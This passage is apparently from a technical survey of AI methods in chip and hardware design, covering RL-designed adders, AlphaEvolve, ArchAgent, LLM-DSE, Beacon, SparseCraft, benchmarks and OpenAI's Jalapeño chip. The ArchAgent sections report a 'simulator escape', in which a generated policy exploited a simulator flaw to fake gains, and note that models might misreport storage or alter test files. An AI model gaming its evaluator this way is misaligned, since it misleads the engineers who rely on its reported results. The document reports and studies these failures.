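| ArchAgent with Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 3 | 0.87 ± 0.15 |
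| Hill climbing | 100 | 1 | 1.65 |
| Hill climbing | 50 | 1 | 1.61 |
| Random search | 100 | 1 | 1.51 |

The best run passed hill climbing's final score within 18 evaluations, but the average lead at 50 evaluations is smaller than the spread between runs. With the weaker language model, the search ended below the all-H100 system it was meant to improve on. Emani and Manjusha acknowledge that part of the gain comes from using newer B200 GPUs. The best design's speedup was 1.72 for training and 1.67 for serving. One scientific workload reached 4.76, which raised the average. The serving figure may be too high because the analytical model ignores network congestion and the time to move the KV cache from the prefill chips to the decode chips.

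## Arithmetic circuits designed by reinforcement learning and language models

The searches described so far treat multipliers and adders as finished parts. They determine how many of these parts a chip has and how to keep them in use, but not which logic gates each part contains. A 256 by 256 systolic array repeats one multiply-add circuit 65,536 times, so even a small saving in that circuit adds up across the array.

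### How an adder computes its carries

An adder works column by column, as people do on paper, and the carries are the slow part. The adder can't produce the top column's final digit until it has computed the carry into that column, which may depend on every column below.

Each column needs only two facts about its two input bits. It generates a carry if both bits are 1 (g = 1), and it propagates a carry from below if exactly one of them is 1 (p = 1). An operator, written ∘, combines the facts for an upper and a lower group of columns:

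**(g₁, p₁) ∘ (g₀, p₀) = (g₁ + p₁g₀, p₁p₀)**

The plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and". The combined group generates a carry if the upper part does, or if the lower part does and the upper part passes it on. It propagates a carry only if both parts do.

Take 11 + 6, which is 1011 + 0110 in binary:

| | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 1 | Column 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
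| Second number | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (g, p) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The simplest adder, called ripple-carry, combines the columns one after another, starting from the lowest, which takes three operators here. Combining columns 1 and 0 gives (1, 0) ∘ (0, 1) = (1, 0), so a carry leaves column 1. Combining column 2 with that result gives (0, 1) ∘ (1, 0) = (1, 0), and column 3 gives (1, 0) again. With carries out of columns 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 10001, or 17.

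The grouping doesn't affect the answer, so a faster adder can combine columns 3 and 2 while it combines columns 1 and 0. The upper pair gives (0, 1) ∘ (0, 1) = (0, 1). In the second step, the adder combines this result with the lower pair's (1, 0) to get the carry out of column 3. At the same time, it combines column 2 with the lower pair's result to get the carry out of column 2. This adder needs four operators instead of three but only two steps.

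A prefix graph is a diagram of such a scheme, with one node for each operator. Engineers have used a few regular patterns for decades. For 64-bit numbers, they compare as follows:

| Prefix graph | Operators | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 63 | 63 |
| Brent–Kung | 120 | 10 |
| Sklansky | 192 | 6 |
| Kogge–Stone | 321 | 6 |

More operators take up more area, and more steps usually mean a longer delay. Delay also depends on how many operators each result feeds. In the last step of a Sklansky adder, one result feeds 32 operators, and driving that many gates takes extra time or larger transistors. Kogge–Stone avoids this bottleneck but uses more operators and wiring. An enormous number of irregular graphs lie between these patterns, and some offer better trade-offs.

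### PrefixRL

Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2022), in *PrefixRL*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent at Nvidia to find such graphs. The agent starts from a ripple-carry or Sklansky graph and changes it one node at a time:

1. The program stores the graph as a grid, in which the node at row i and column j covers the bits from i down to j. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 optional nodes, which allows at most 2¹⁹⁵³ graphs.
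2. The agent adds or deletes one optional node.
3. The program repairs the graph if any node now lacks an input. Suppose the agent adds a node for columns 3 to 1 to the four-bit ripple-carry graph. That node has to combine column 3 with a result for columns 2 to 1, which doesn't exist yet, so the program adds it. The agent may not delete nodes that others depend on, because the repair would only restore them.
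4. Synthesis software turns the graph into logic gates and optimises them for four target delays, for example by resizing gates. The program then draws a curve of area against delay through the four results.
5. The agent's reward has two parts, the reduction in area and the reduction in delay since the previous graph.

Since the repair step leaves only valid prefix graphs, every design adds correctly, and engineers don't need to check its logic separately.

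A neural network predicts the future reductions in area and delay for each possible change. The agent usually takes the change with the highest weighted sum:

**w × predicted reduction in area + (1 − w) × predicted reduction in delay**

The program first scales area and delay to comparable units. A reduction in either one three moves later still counts 42% as much as an immediate one, so the agent can accept a worse graph on the way to a better one. Roy and colleagues trained agents with 15 weightings of area against delay to get a range of adders, from small to fast.

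Synthesis took about 36 seconds for each 64-bit graph, and training took 500,000 steps. The team ran synthesis on many processors in parallel and reused stored results for graphs the agent had already visited. A 64-bit training run took about five days, compared with an estimated 44 days without the parallel system. Nvidia's 2022 technical blog post *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* says the 64-bit case took over 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs for each GPU.

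At every delay, the agents' adders were at least as good as all the published designs in the comparison. The 32-bit adders saved 2 to 8% of the area over most of the delay range and 16.0% at a very short delay. The 64-bit adders saved 12 to 20% in the middle of the range and 30.2% at most. The 64-bit problem gave the agent more room to improve, even though it had to use a network of the same size.

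These results came from open-source synthesis software and an open-source library of gates. To test whether they carried over to industrial tools, Roy and colleagues synthesised seven of the adders with commercial software for an 8-nanometre process. The adders were smaller and faster than the software's own, except at the shortest delay. According to the Nvidia blog post, the best 64-bit PrefixRL adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool at the same delay.

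According to the post, Nvidia also used nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits in its Hopper GPU architecture. That number includes every copy of each design and doesn't measure how much faster or smaller the circuits made the GPU. If each were a 64-bit adder with around 5,000 transistors, together they would make up less than 0.1% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

### Why the agent needed real synthesis

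Synthesis accounts for most of the computation, so Roy and colleagues also trained agents using a simple formula in its place. The formula assigns each node an area of 1 and a delay of 1 plus half the number of nodes it feeds. By this measure, the agents' 32-bit adders beat those from simulated annealing, with 11.7% less area at the shortest delay.

After synthesis, however, the ordinary Sklansky adder could reach shorter delays with less area than either. Synthesis software can fix some weaknesses of a graph, for example by adding buffers where one gate feeds many others. The formula doesn't account for this, so the agents had learned to avoid problems that the software would have fixed.

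PrefixRL's reward was incomplete too. It left out power because simulating it would have taken too much computation. It was also calculated as if all input bits arrived at the same time, which isn't true of an adder inside a multiplier.

### From adders to multipliers

A multiplier first multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. For two 8-bit numbers, this gives 64 one-bit products, in columns up to eight bits tall. Small circuits called compressors then reduce the columns. The usual compressor takes three bits from a column and returns one bit to the same column and a carry to the next. After four rounds, each column has at most two bits, and a prefix adder adds the two remaining rows. Designers can search over both the arrangement of compressors and the final adder.

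*RL-MUL* (2023), by Zuo, Ouyang and Ma, used a reinforcement learning agent to add, remove or replace compressors one at a time. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs*, treated both parts as games in which the program builds a tree. They report adders with up to 26% less delay and up to 30% less area than PrefixRL's, and multipliers up to 49% faster and 45% smaller than RL-MUL's. These are the largest gains on each measure, and a single design may not achieve both.

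Two other methods rely less on reinforcement learning. *CircuitVAE* (2024), also from Nvidia, compresses prefix graphs into a continuous space, as VAESA does with chip settings, and searches that space by gradient descent. It typically found smaller and faster 64-bit adders than reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms did, with fewer than half as many syntheses. *UFO-MAC* (2024) uses integer programming to arrange the compressors and designs the final adder for bits that arrive at different times. Its multipliers outperformed earlier designs and those from commercial libraries.

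Integer programming has been strongly competitive with learned policies for designing arithmetic circuits, as it has for dividing models across chips. But the adder and multiplier results come from different circuits and test conditions, so they don't show which search method is best overall.

### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

A language model can edit a circuit's code directly, so it isn't limited to one kind of graph. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary search. In the loop described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an engineer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and a program that scores new versions. The language model proposes changes to versions from a database, the scoring program tests the results, and only correct, high-scoring versions enter the database.

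*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this approach works only in fields with automatic evaluators. Circuit design is one such field because software can check a circuit's behaviour and estimate its area and power.

Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code (a common form of RTL) for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in the white paper *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The new circuit had to pass tests showing that it still worked correctly, and TPU designers confirmed the change before Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

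The gain was probably small. The white paper gives no figure for area or power, and says synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same simplification. The finished chip might have been just as small without AlphaEvolve, although removing the bits earlier gives engineers cleaner code.

### Moving work between clock cycles

OpenAI's models have made larger changes. In its November 2026 post *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI describes improvements to the arithmetic circuits of Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip, and to designs by the chipmaker AMD. The work on Jalapeño began in early 2025 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

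The models tried different logic, let several operations share hardware and moved calculations between clock cycles. Synthesis tools are much more restricted. According to *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, they simplify the logic within the structure set by the RTL, including the position of the registers that hold data between clock cycles.

The article illustrates this with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. A chain of adders performs 15 additions one after another, while a tree performs the same 15 in four levels. If the calculation takes two cycles, registers must hold the intermediate results in between:

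| Position of the registers | Numbers to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| After the multiplications | 16 numbers of 16 bits | 256 |
| After the first level of additions | 8 numbers of 17 bits | 136 |
| After the second level | 4 numbers of 18 bits | 72 |

Moving the registers later saves storage, but the first cycle then has more work to do, and the chip may need a slower clock.

Such changes are also harder to verify than a new prefix graph. A multiplier that finishes in one cycle instead of two gives the right answer a cycle early, so the surrounding circuits may read it at the wrong time. Removing a register can also cause an error that appears only when the next circuit pauses, because new data arriving during the pause may overwrite a result that the register used to hold. Testing a few sums wouldn't reveal this, so engineers need to show that the old and new circuits respond acceptably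 to every permitted sequence of inputs, including pauses and resets.

For the AMD designs, OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL and used Synopsys design software to check that each change preserved the circuit's behaviour and to estimate power, performance and area. OpenAI did not disclose which equivalence checks it ran or how many versions the models tried, according to 雷峰网.

### Savings in blocks and in chips

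OpenAI's results cover circuits of very different sizes:

| Circuit | Reported improvement |
|---|---|
| One Jalapeño multiplier | About 15% less cell area, and one clock cycle instead of two |
| One Jalapeño adder | About 15% less cell area, still two cycles |
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less cell area |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less cell area |
| Blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA |
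| Important blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | PPA better by a single-digit percentage |

Cell area is the space that logic gates and registers take up, excluding the wiring between them. The figures for the two Jalapeño units are OpenAI's estimates of the combined effect of the models' changes. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says OpenAI confirmed the improvements during tests of the manufactured chip. Those tests can show that the new circuits work, but measuring the exact saving would require a second design without the changes.

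The percentages for the whole chip must be smaller, because memory, wiring and other circuits take up much of it. On a chip with the first TPU's proportions, making the arithmetic units 10% smaller would free only 3% of the chip's area. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the optimised circuits helped the team fit more computing power into the chip during its nine-month path to tape-out. So the team used at least some of the saved area for performance instead of a smaller chip.

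The AMD result is impressive because engineers had already spent years optimising the GPU blocks. OpenAI says the two companies made about a year of progress in under five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and added others to the production files for later versions. Unlike the Jalapeño circuits, these changes had not been measured in a finished chip when OpenAI published its results.

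The headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, suggests a larger gain because it applies the percentage to the GPU design. OpenAI reported 14% as the highest figure among particular blocks. The figure also combines power, speed and area, and OpenAI did not publish the separate changes. If PPA means speed divided by the product of power and area, a 14% gain could come from 3% more speed, 5% less power and 5% less area, so it need not mean 14% more speed.

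### From arithmetic circuits to small processors

OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two open-source 32-bit processors. In one task, a model improved the existing RTL, and in the other, it designed a new processor from a written specification. The score combined instructions per clock cycle on hidden test programs with an estimated clock speed. A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or was more than 16 times as large as the original.

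With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex, when improving existing designs. Its average on PicoRV32 was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. All five models did better when they designed a processor from the specification. On that task, GPT-6.2 Astra's normalised scores were above 0.7 for PicoRV32 and about 0.75 for Ibex.

Part of that advantage may come from the rules. A new design could leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and some extra instructions. The generous area limit also let models use more hardware to increase speed, which a commercial chip designer often can't do. The clock speeds were estimated before layout, when wire lengths were still unknown.

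OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate chip-design software as an engineer would. It is meant to use reports on timing, area and failed checks to revise the circuit.

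## Language-model agents that propose and test architectures

Most of the searches described so far choose values for settings that engineers listed in advance. Apollo can make a buffer larger or smaller, but it can't invent a new rule for what the buffer should keep. A language model can write such a rule because architects often describe new mechanisms as simulator code, which the model can produce. AlphaEvolve rewrote one arithmetic circuit of a TPU in a similar way. Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have since used AlphaEvolve to design larger processor mechanisms.

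### ArchAgent

In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory that a processor's hardware fills automatically, and a replacement policy is the rule for choosing which block of data to evict when the cache is full. The simplest common policy, least recently used (LRU), evicts the block that has gone unused for longest. Mockingjay, the best earlier policy on the standard SPEC 2006 programs, predicts when the program will next need each block and evicts the one with the latest predicted use.

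ArchAgent searches as follows:

1. It assembles a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert architect and win a cache-design championship. The prompt also gives a storage limit of 48 KB, notes on the simulator, and a changing selection of earlier policies and research.
2. Two Gemini 2.5 models, a fast one and one that reasons at greater length, rewrite the policy's C++ code. The search starts from Mockingjay's code, because starting from simpler policies such as LRU made slower progress.
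3. ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator, replays recorded programs with the new policy. The score is the number of instructions per clock cycle relative to LRU, with a deduction for long code.
4. AlphaEvolve's database keeps a varied population of scored policies and supplies examples for the next prompt.

A full test of one billion instructions can take over 12 hours, so for the SPEC programs the search used shorter runs that finished within an hour. The team then ran the full test on the final policy.

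One mechanism that ArchAgent added counts how often the program has used each block since that block entered the cache. Suppose Mockingjay predicts that the program will need block A in 10 steps and block B in 8. Mockingjay would evict A, the block with the later predicted use. If the program has already used A three times and B never, and each use subtracts one step from the prediction, the new policy lowers A's prediction to 7 and evicts B instead. This counter and a rule that admits new blocks more cautiously when the cache is under pressure produced most of the improvement on SPEC.

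The table shows the gains with prefetching, in which the hardware loads data before the program asks for it.

| Test | Best earlier policy | Gain over it | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Google workloads, four cores | SHiP | 5.3% | 2 days |
| 19 SPEC 2006 programs, one core | Mockingjay | 0.9% | 18 days |
| The same programs, with constants tuned for each | Mockingjay | 2.4% | Under 8 days of tuning |

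A gain of 0.9% is small, but researchers have worked on these programs for years, and Mockingjay beat its predecessor by only 1.2%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times as fast as human designers. That comparison uses the designers' own estimates of their development time.

The larger gain on Google's workloads partly reflects how poorly some earlier policies suited them. Mockingjay ran 9.5% slower than LRU there, while SHiP ran 2.9% faster and ArchAgent's policy 8.2% faster. ArchAgent removed Mockingjay's main components and produced a design close to SHiP, which learns which instructions load data that the program will reuse. The new policy adapts sooner than SHiP because it learns at every access rather than when a block leaves the cache. The search and the final test used the same 11 workloads, so the result doesn't show how well the policy would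 perform on others.

The third row of the table comes from ordinary parameter tuning. ArchAgent changed only 13 constants in its finished policy, separately for each program. This added 1.5%, more than the new mechanisms had gained over Mockingjay. This tuning would be usable only on a chip that let software change those constants, and the operator would have to know which program was about to run. Mockingjay was not tuned this way in the comparison.

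These policies would not speed up a TPU's matrix unit, because the compiler decides in advance what the TPU's buffers hold. However, GPUs and the host processors in AI datacenters do have caches. For accelerators, the method is more useful than the policies, because it could apply to any mechanism that engineers can write as simulator code and score automatically. The method also carries a risk that is smaller in parameter searches.

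### Simulator escapes

An early ArchAgent policy called Policy12 appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% on SPEC, several times the margin of the policy that actually won. The apparent gain came from a flaw in ChampSim. When a processor writes data, the last-level cache normally stores it, which may mean evicting another block. Under Policy12, the cache didn't store some writes. A real chip would then have to send them to main memory, but ChampSim doesn't support this, so it dropped them. This left more room in the cache for useful blocks and reduced memory traffic, so the program seemed to run faster.

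ChampSim's code included a check for this error, but the team needed a fast simulator, and the compiler removes such checks when it optimises for speed. The simulator also replays a recorded list of memory accesses without computing the program's results, so the lost data never produced a wrong answer.

Gupta and colleagues call this a simulator escape. A parameter search can similarly find designs whose speed a learned model overestimates, but it can exploit only the errors that its listed settings expose. New code can put a simulator into states that its developers never expected.

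The team proposes using simulators that are better verified or closer to the real hardware, such as RTL simulation or emulation on FPGAs. These would also show how a new mechanism affects area, power and clock speed. Some limits are easy to enforce automatically. For example, the team wrote a program that rejected overly long code. Storage is harder to work out from C++ code. The models also sometimes ignored instructions in the prompt, so people still had to check that the final policies were realistic.

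*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) automated part of the storage check. The system designs prefetchers for three levels of cache. Every candidate must include a function that reports how much storage it uses, and the system rejects any candidate over the limit. The language model also writes this function and could misreport the storage, so the prompt demands honest reporting, other language models reviewed the code, and a person checked the final design.

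Prefetchers at different cache levels can interfere with one another, so the search improved one level at a time, keeping the others fixed, then changed all three together. After two months, it had a design that beat BertiGO, the winner of a 2026 prefetching championship, by 0.3% on workloads that the championship had held back for evaluation. With one core and low memory bandwidth, the design ran 4.6% faster than the championship's baseline, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO. With several cores, it was about 1.5% slower than BertiGO, because multi-core simulations took so long that the search included them only in its last stage.

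The first stage alone tested more than 12,000 candidates. About half failed or contributed nothing, and the average candidate did not improve over time even though the best one did. Gonzalez and colleagues say that the design's novelty is limited and that language models are mainly good at combining existing ideas.

Neither version is related to the cluster-planning ArchAgent that Emani and Manjusha built.

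### Agents that choose accelerator settings

Language-model searches for accelerators have mostly gone back to choosing settings, but they use more information from each test than a single score.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-DSE*, applied this approach to high-level synthesis, in which software translates C or C++ code into RTL. Engineers add instructions to the code, called directives, that specify for example how many iterations of a loop the hardware should run at once. A program can have about 10¹³ combinations of directives, and testing one can take hours. LLM-DSE divides the search among four language-model roles:

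1. A router picks an earlier design to improve and sends it to suitable specialists.
2. Each specialist proposes a new value for one directive, to raise speed or to save hardware.
3. An arbitrator selects the few proposals worth testing.
4. A critic compares each result with the previous design, which differs in only one directive, and writes advice for the next round.

In tests on ten programs, with eight hours for each, LLM-DSE's designs ran 1.87 times as fast (geometric mean) as those from AutoDSE, which follows hand-written rules. The 2.55 speedup emphasised in the paper is an arithmetic mean, raised by two programs with sevenfold speedups. When AutoDSE had 24 hours, LLM-DSE's speedup over it fell to 1.30.

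HARP, a search guided by a graph neural network trained on designs from 24-hour AutoDSE runs, came much closer to LLM-DSE. It was only 4% behind on average and did better on three of the ten programs, including one where its design ran 2.7 times as fast as LLM-DSE's. LLM-DSE's main advantage over HARP is therefore that it doesn't need the training data. An LLM-DSE search using GPT-4o cost $1 to $7.

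The designs were faster than AutoDSE's only when the language model filled most of the roles. With a language-model arbitrator and fixed rules for the other roles, they were slower. Adding language-model specialists made them nearly as fast as AutoDSE's, and using the language model for the router and critic as well made them faster.

### Beacon and the use of simulation reports

*Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) designs accelerators made of several chiplets, each with its own dataflow, buffer size and number of multipliers. In one run, evaluating a design took 20 minutes on average because the program also had to search for a mapping. Beacon's agents read the simulator's full report. The first agent finds the layers that limit performance, the second works out the cause, and the third looks up similar cases from earlier in the search and proposes a change.

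A small example with 324 possible designs, in which two chiplets share the work of an attention layer, shows how the report can help. Bayesian optimisation tried a large multiplier array with a 2 MB buffer on the first chiplet and got a very poor score. The score didn't show whether the array or the buffer was at fault, so the search avoided large arrays and tried one with an 8 MB buffer only after more than 60 evaluations. It reached the best design at the 86th. The language model identified the bottleneck operation from the first report, chose the large array and the large buffer together, and needed five evaluations.

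In the main test, each method had 100 evaluations to minimise a score of latency × energy × cost, with a penalty for missing a computing-power target. The best non-language method's score was 4.8 times Beacon's at a target of 64 trillion operations per second, 4.4 times at 512 trillion and 1.3 times at 2,048 trillion. If the difference is spread evenly across latency, energy and cost, a factor of 4.8 means about 69% more of each, and a factor of 1.3 means about 10% more.

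Every method in the comparison had the same number of evaluations, but random search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning could move a numerical setting only to the next permitted value. One of Beacon's tools can set several parameters to any permitted value at once. Over 100 rounds, this difference could account for a considerable part of Beacon's lead. CriticNPU, which also describes the bottleneck to a language model, had no such lead over Bayesian optimisation.

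Beacon's design for 512 trillion operations has eight chiplets. Seven use a weight-stationary dataflow, which suits the layers with large weight matrices, and one uses an output-stationary dataflow for part of the attention calculation. The search cost about $5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model. With Claude Opus 4.8, it cost $224 and produced a design that scored 28% worse, while with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost $49 and produced one that scored 10% better. Using one agent for all three roles made the score 50% worse.

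### CHIA and SparseCraft

Agents that edit hardware code need many tools to work together, and some of those tools run for days. The ArchAgent team had to restart multi-day simulations from the beginning whenever a machine went down for maintenance. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for such projects. An engineer describes the process as a graph in which each node runs a tool, such as a language model, ChampSim, FireSim or commercial chip-design software. CHIA assigns each node to a suitable machine and can retry nodes that fail. The engineer decides which steps always run in a fixed order and which the agent may start itself.

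CHIA can also run the agent in a separate container to keep it from copying a reference design or reading confidential factory data. This protects against errors and shortcuts, but Cui and colleagues did not design it to withstand a malicious model. In one of their tests, agents added features to the RTL of an open-source processor. The modified processor ran the complete SPEC 2006 suite, more than 25 trillion instructions, and performed better without a lower clock speed or a larger area. Running programs to completion is a much stricter test than replaying part of a trace, because a lost write can produce a wrong result or a crash.

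In *SparseCraft*, Samartha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used CHIA to adapt the Gemmini accelerator to sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. Claude Opus 5.5 proposes a design, and the system simulates the design's RTL cycle by cycle, compares every output bit for bit with the correct answer, and synthesises the circuit to measure its area and clock speed. The system also checks that the agent hasn't altered the test files, and it estimates energy with a model that uses activity counts from the simulation.

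In a gate-level simulation of this workload, adding circuitry to switch off a multiplier when an input is zero raised the energy per cycle by 23%, although this technique is commonly assumed to save energy.

The table compares methods on one sparse layer, with 15 evaluations per method. The score is the inverse of energy × time × area, relative to the original Gemmini. The best values in a row may come from different designs.

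| Method | Billion operations per second per watt | Score | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemmini | 2.7 | 1 | 106,650 |
| Best expert configuration | 28.9 | 77 | 20,075 |
| Random search | 32.6 | 65 | 24,562 |
| Greedy search | 4.1 | 1.5 | 106,650 |
| Bayesian-style search (MOTPE) | 25.6 | 18 | 38,986 |
| Agent, standard | 44.5 | 159 | 19,638 |
| Agent, pushed to explore | 45.0 | 164 | 19,354 |

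The agent's designs were barely faster than the expert configuration, but they used less energy and area, partly because the agent removed a normalisation unit that this layer never uses.

The agent also had hints that the other searches lacked. It was told in its prompt that keeping one of the matrices on the chip and shrinking the main buffer would help, and the standard agent made those two changes first. Greedy search used its 15 evaluations on less important settings and never tried either change. Each method had only one run, so luck may explain part of the differences. A fairer test would start the conventional searches from a design that already included both changes.

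The agent could rewrite parts of the RTL, but it changed only existing hardware parameters and software options. The results depended heavily on the workload. On a BERT layer with most of its weights removed, the standard agent's design was only 1.16 times as energy-efficient as the original Gemmini, compared with 3.44 times for the expert configuration. A separate search for that layer found a design that was 4.43 times as efficient as the original. One search cost about $8 in model fees, so an engineer could afford a new search for each workload, but a manufactured chip has to run many workloads.

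### Tests of complete designs

*HSCO-Bench* (Tsai, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can go all the way from software to working hardware. The agent receives a C program and an accelerator template. It must find the slow part of the program, design an accelerator for it, write the software that controls the accelerator, and connect it to a small processor on an FPGA. The benchmark has ten programs, mostly neural networks. The score is the speedup over running the program on the processor alone, and a failed attempt counts as no speedup.

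Claude Opus 4.6 produced working systems for seven of the ten programs, with an average speedup of 2.3× across all ten. GPT-5.4 succeeded on five, with an average of 1.9×, but achieved the highest single speedup, 16.2×. Two of its five working systems gave no speedup. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 produced at most one working system each, and none of these was faster than the processor.

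Many failures occurred at the interface between hardware and software. Gemini's designs often had outdated device numbers, and GPT-5.4 had trouble implementing data transfers between memory and the accelerator. Successful designs usually contained a single matrix multiplier, and none used more than an additional 24% of the FPGA's resources. The speedups are relative to the processor, which is an easy baseline, so they don't show how the designs would compare with an engineer's accelerator.

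*AIChipBench*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), covers newer models and sets a stricter standard of correctness. Agents write RTL that runs small language models such as Llama 3.2, with every rounding step specified in advance. The first part of the benchmark has 12 tasks and uses hidden inputs, resets and memory delays to test whether the finished design is exactly right. In the second part, the agent starts from a correct design and must make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more logic. The overall score multiplies the two success rates, so an agent with rates of 52% and 48% gets a score of 25.

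| Agent | Correct designs | Successful speedups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52% | 48% | 25.0 |
| Sol 5.6 | 62% | 39% | 24.5 |
| Astra 6 | 52% | 32% | 16.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 57% | 29% | 16.5 |

The hardest errors involve data that the chip stores for later, such as the KV cache. For example, if a circuit saves a result while the next circuit is too busy to accept it, a faulty design may save the same result again. The current word is still correct, but the extra entry causes a wrong word several steps later. Agents succeeded in 295 of 384 attempts when the tests identified the first stored value that went wrong, compared with 144 when the tests reported only wrong outputs.

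Passing the hidden tests didn't guarantee a correct design either. Wang and colleagues retested 69 accepted designs on new sequences, and 45 failed at least once within the number of steps the original tests had covered. Failures were rare in each design, and 96% of all sequences were exact, but a chip with such a fault would still give wrong answers in use.

The agents did better when they had a working accelerator to adapt. For the four models they attempted both with and without one, they succeeded in 58% of attempts with it and 34% without it. Optimisation often introduced new errors, and 37% of the attempts to speed up a correct design ended without a correct design. The successful attempts typically raised throughput by 12% to 17%. Including the time spent on failures, each success took 25 to 43 hours of agent time.

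## How AI developers design their own chips, and what AI contributed

OpenAI has used its language models on the design of its inference chip, Jalapeño, which is far larger than the benchmark circuits. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip* (Lorica, 2026) that the project began when chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman looked for ways to lower the cost of inference. They had already talked to several chip start-ups. Jalapeño isn't meant for training, and OpenAI has no plans to sell it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

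### A slice of memory for every core

Jalapeño can do 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and read 15.4 trillion bytes a second from 216 GiB of HBM4, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. These figures come from *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report on OpenAI's August talk. The chip's ridge point, the ratio of its arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth, is therefore about 870 operations per byte. Google's TPU 8i has a ridge point of 1,170, so Jalapeño has more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. OpenAI rates the chip at 700 watts.

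OpenAI's engineers argued that bandwidth alone doesn't make a chip fast. A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters takes up about 0.5 TB, and Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* calculates that 128 Jalapeño chips together could read all of it more than 2,000 times a second. Real systems produce tokens much more slowly because data take long routes across a chip, cores compete for the same memory, and some cores wait while others finish.

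Jalapeño therefore has 64 core slices, each paired with its own slice of HBM. On average, a core slice gets 3.4 GiB of memory and 240 GB/s of bandwidth. Software places the weights and the KV cache so that cores mostly read from their own HBM slices. Cores combine partial results over a dedicated network, and a general on-chip network carries the remaining traffic.

TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* concludes from OpenAI's patents that the cores use weight-stationary systolic arrays, like those in the TPU. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño* for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that the chip loses less efficiency than the TPU on smaller matrices. The cores also have caches and fetch data early in hardware, while most accelerators leave this to software. This reduces fixed delays but makes performance harder to predict, so OpenAI uses its coding models to tune the kernels.

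Some operators use separate groups of chips for prefill and decode. OpenAI decided against this because the relative demand for the two phases changes during the day, and chips in the less busy group would sit idle. The KV cache would also have to move between groups. For LLaMA-3 8B, the 17.2 GB cache of a 128,000-token conversation would take about 29 milliseconds to cross a 600 GB/s link. Jalapeño keeps the cache in place and switches off the circuits that a phase doesn't need. Shan and colleagues note that separate groups can still be more efficient when demand is large and predictable.

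Each rack connects 128 chips at 600 GB/s per chip for tensor-parallel traffic, and 16 racks form a group of 2,048 chips connected at 200 GB/s for expert-parallel traffic.

### OpenAI, Broadcom and Celestica

OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the chip in June that it had designed the architecture around its models, kernels and serving software. It said Broadcom turned the design into a chip that a factory could make and supplied the networking technology, while Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TSMC manufactures the chip on a 3-nanometre process.

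OpenAI gave no team size in its June announcement or its August results, so its labour cannot be compared with the 65 engineer-years that Zhang and colleagues assumed for a datacenter accelerator. According to 新智元's *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), Ho had spent almost nine years at Google, where he was a senior engineering director for TPUs and helped invent machine-learning methods for chip design. Several of the TPU projects worked at the first tape-out.

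OpenAI and Broadcom agreed to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators and network systems over several chip generations. A two-rack Jalapeño system with 128 chips draws roughly 160 kilowatts including the host computers, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would power about 8 million chips. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a custom chip breaks even at a few thousand units, so even a small improvement in Jalapeño's efficiency could pay for a lot of design work.

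### Nine months, 16 months and 19 months

Reports give different development times because they start and stop the clock at different points.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| August 2026 | First detailed benchmarks |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
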